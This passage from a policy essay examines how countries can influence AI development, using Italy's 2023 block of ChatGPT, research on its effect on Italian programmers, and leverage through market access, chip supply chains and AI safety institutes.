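Italy is the clearest case of a democracy acting alone against a leading AI product. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting training data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training.

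In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the sudden block affected work. They compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Italians also searched more for tools that hide a user's location and used Tor, a network that does this, more often. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that users had quickly found ways around the block.

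A drop that lasted two days is weak evidence, and the two economists' later work makes it look weaker. Using data on more than 36,000 users, they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The evidence that Italians looked for workarounds is stronger than any single estimate of lost output.

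Italy's block did not slow AI development, because OpenAI's researchers and data centres were elsewhere. A limit on development would apply to a few companies with enormous data centres, and they couldn't get around it with a cheap app. Programmers would keep the models they already had, so their work would not suffer suddenly, as it may have in Italy. The country imposing the limit would give up some of its lead and improvements it might have had later. Italy's experience is therefore weak evidence of what a country would lose by limiting development, or of how easily companies would evade a limit.

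OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month to regain the Italian market, even though Italy supplied only a small part of its users. European regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT in April, and several opened their own inquiries, but no other EU country followed Italy in blocking the service.

### Countries without frontier developers

Most governments have no frontier developer to slow. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, warns that they could lose influence over the rules for AI if the United States and China treat AI as a contest between themselves. They can still set conditions for selling in their markets, restrict supplies that developers need, or try out policies that others may copy.

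Threatening to restrict market access works best when the demand costs developers little. A developer that earns 3 per cent of its revenue in a country will leave rather than accept a rule that costs it more than that worldwide. It might add an age check to stay, but it would not postpone a training run. The European Union can ask for more because its market is much larger, but companies can still keep a product out of Europe while they continue to develop it. Google did this with Bard, which it opened to Americans in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after Irish regulators had asked for more information about privacy.

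A few countries have stronger leverage through the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory they use. Any of these governments could slow the growth of computing power for every frontier developer at once, including the American ones. Developers would keep the chips they already had, so progress would slow gradually rather than stop.

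These three countries have strong reasons not to try. Chips are among their most valuable exports, and all three rely on American military protection. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, but largely because the United States urged it to, in order to preserve the American lead. Members of Amodei's proposed coalition would similarly deny chips and equipment to adversaries while sharing them with each other.

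Setting an example requires the least power. Britain, which has Google DeepMind's headquarters but a smaller AI industry than the United States, created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The United States founded a similar body, and by May 2024 a group of governments had agreed to form an international network of such institutes, as Roussel and colleagues recount. These institutes can test models and warn other governments, but Britain's still depends mostly on American companies for access to the models it tests.
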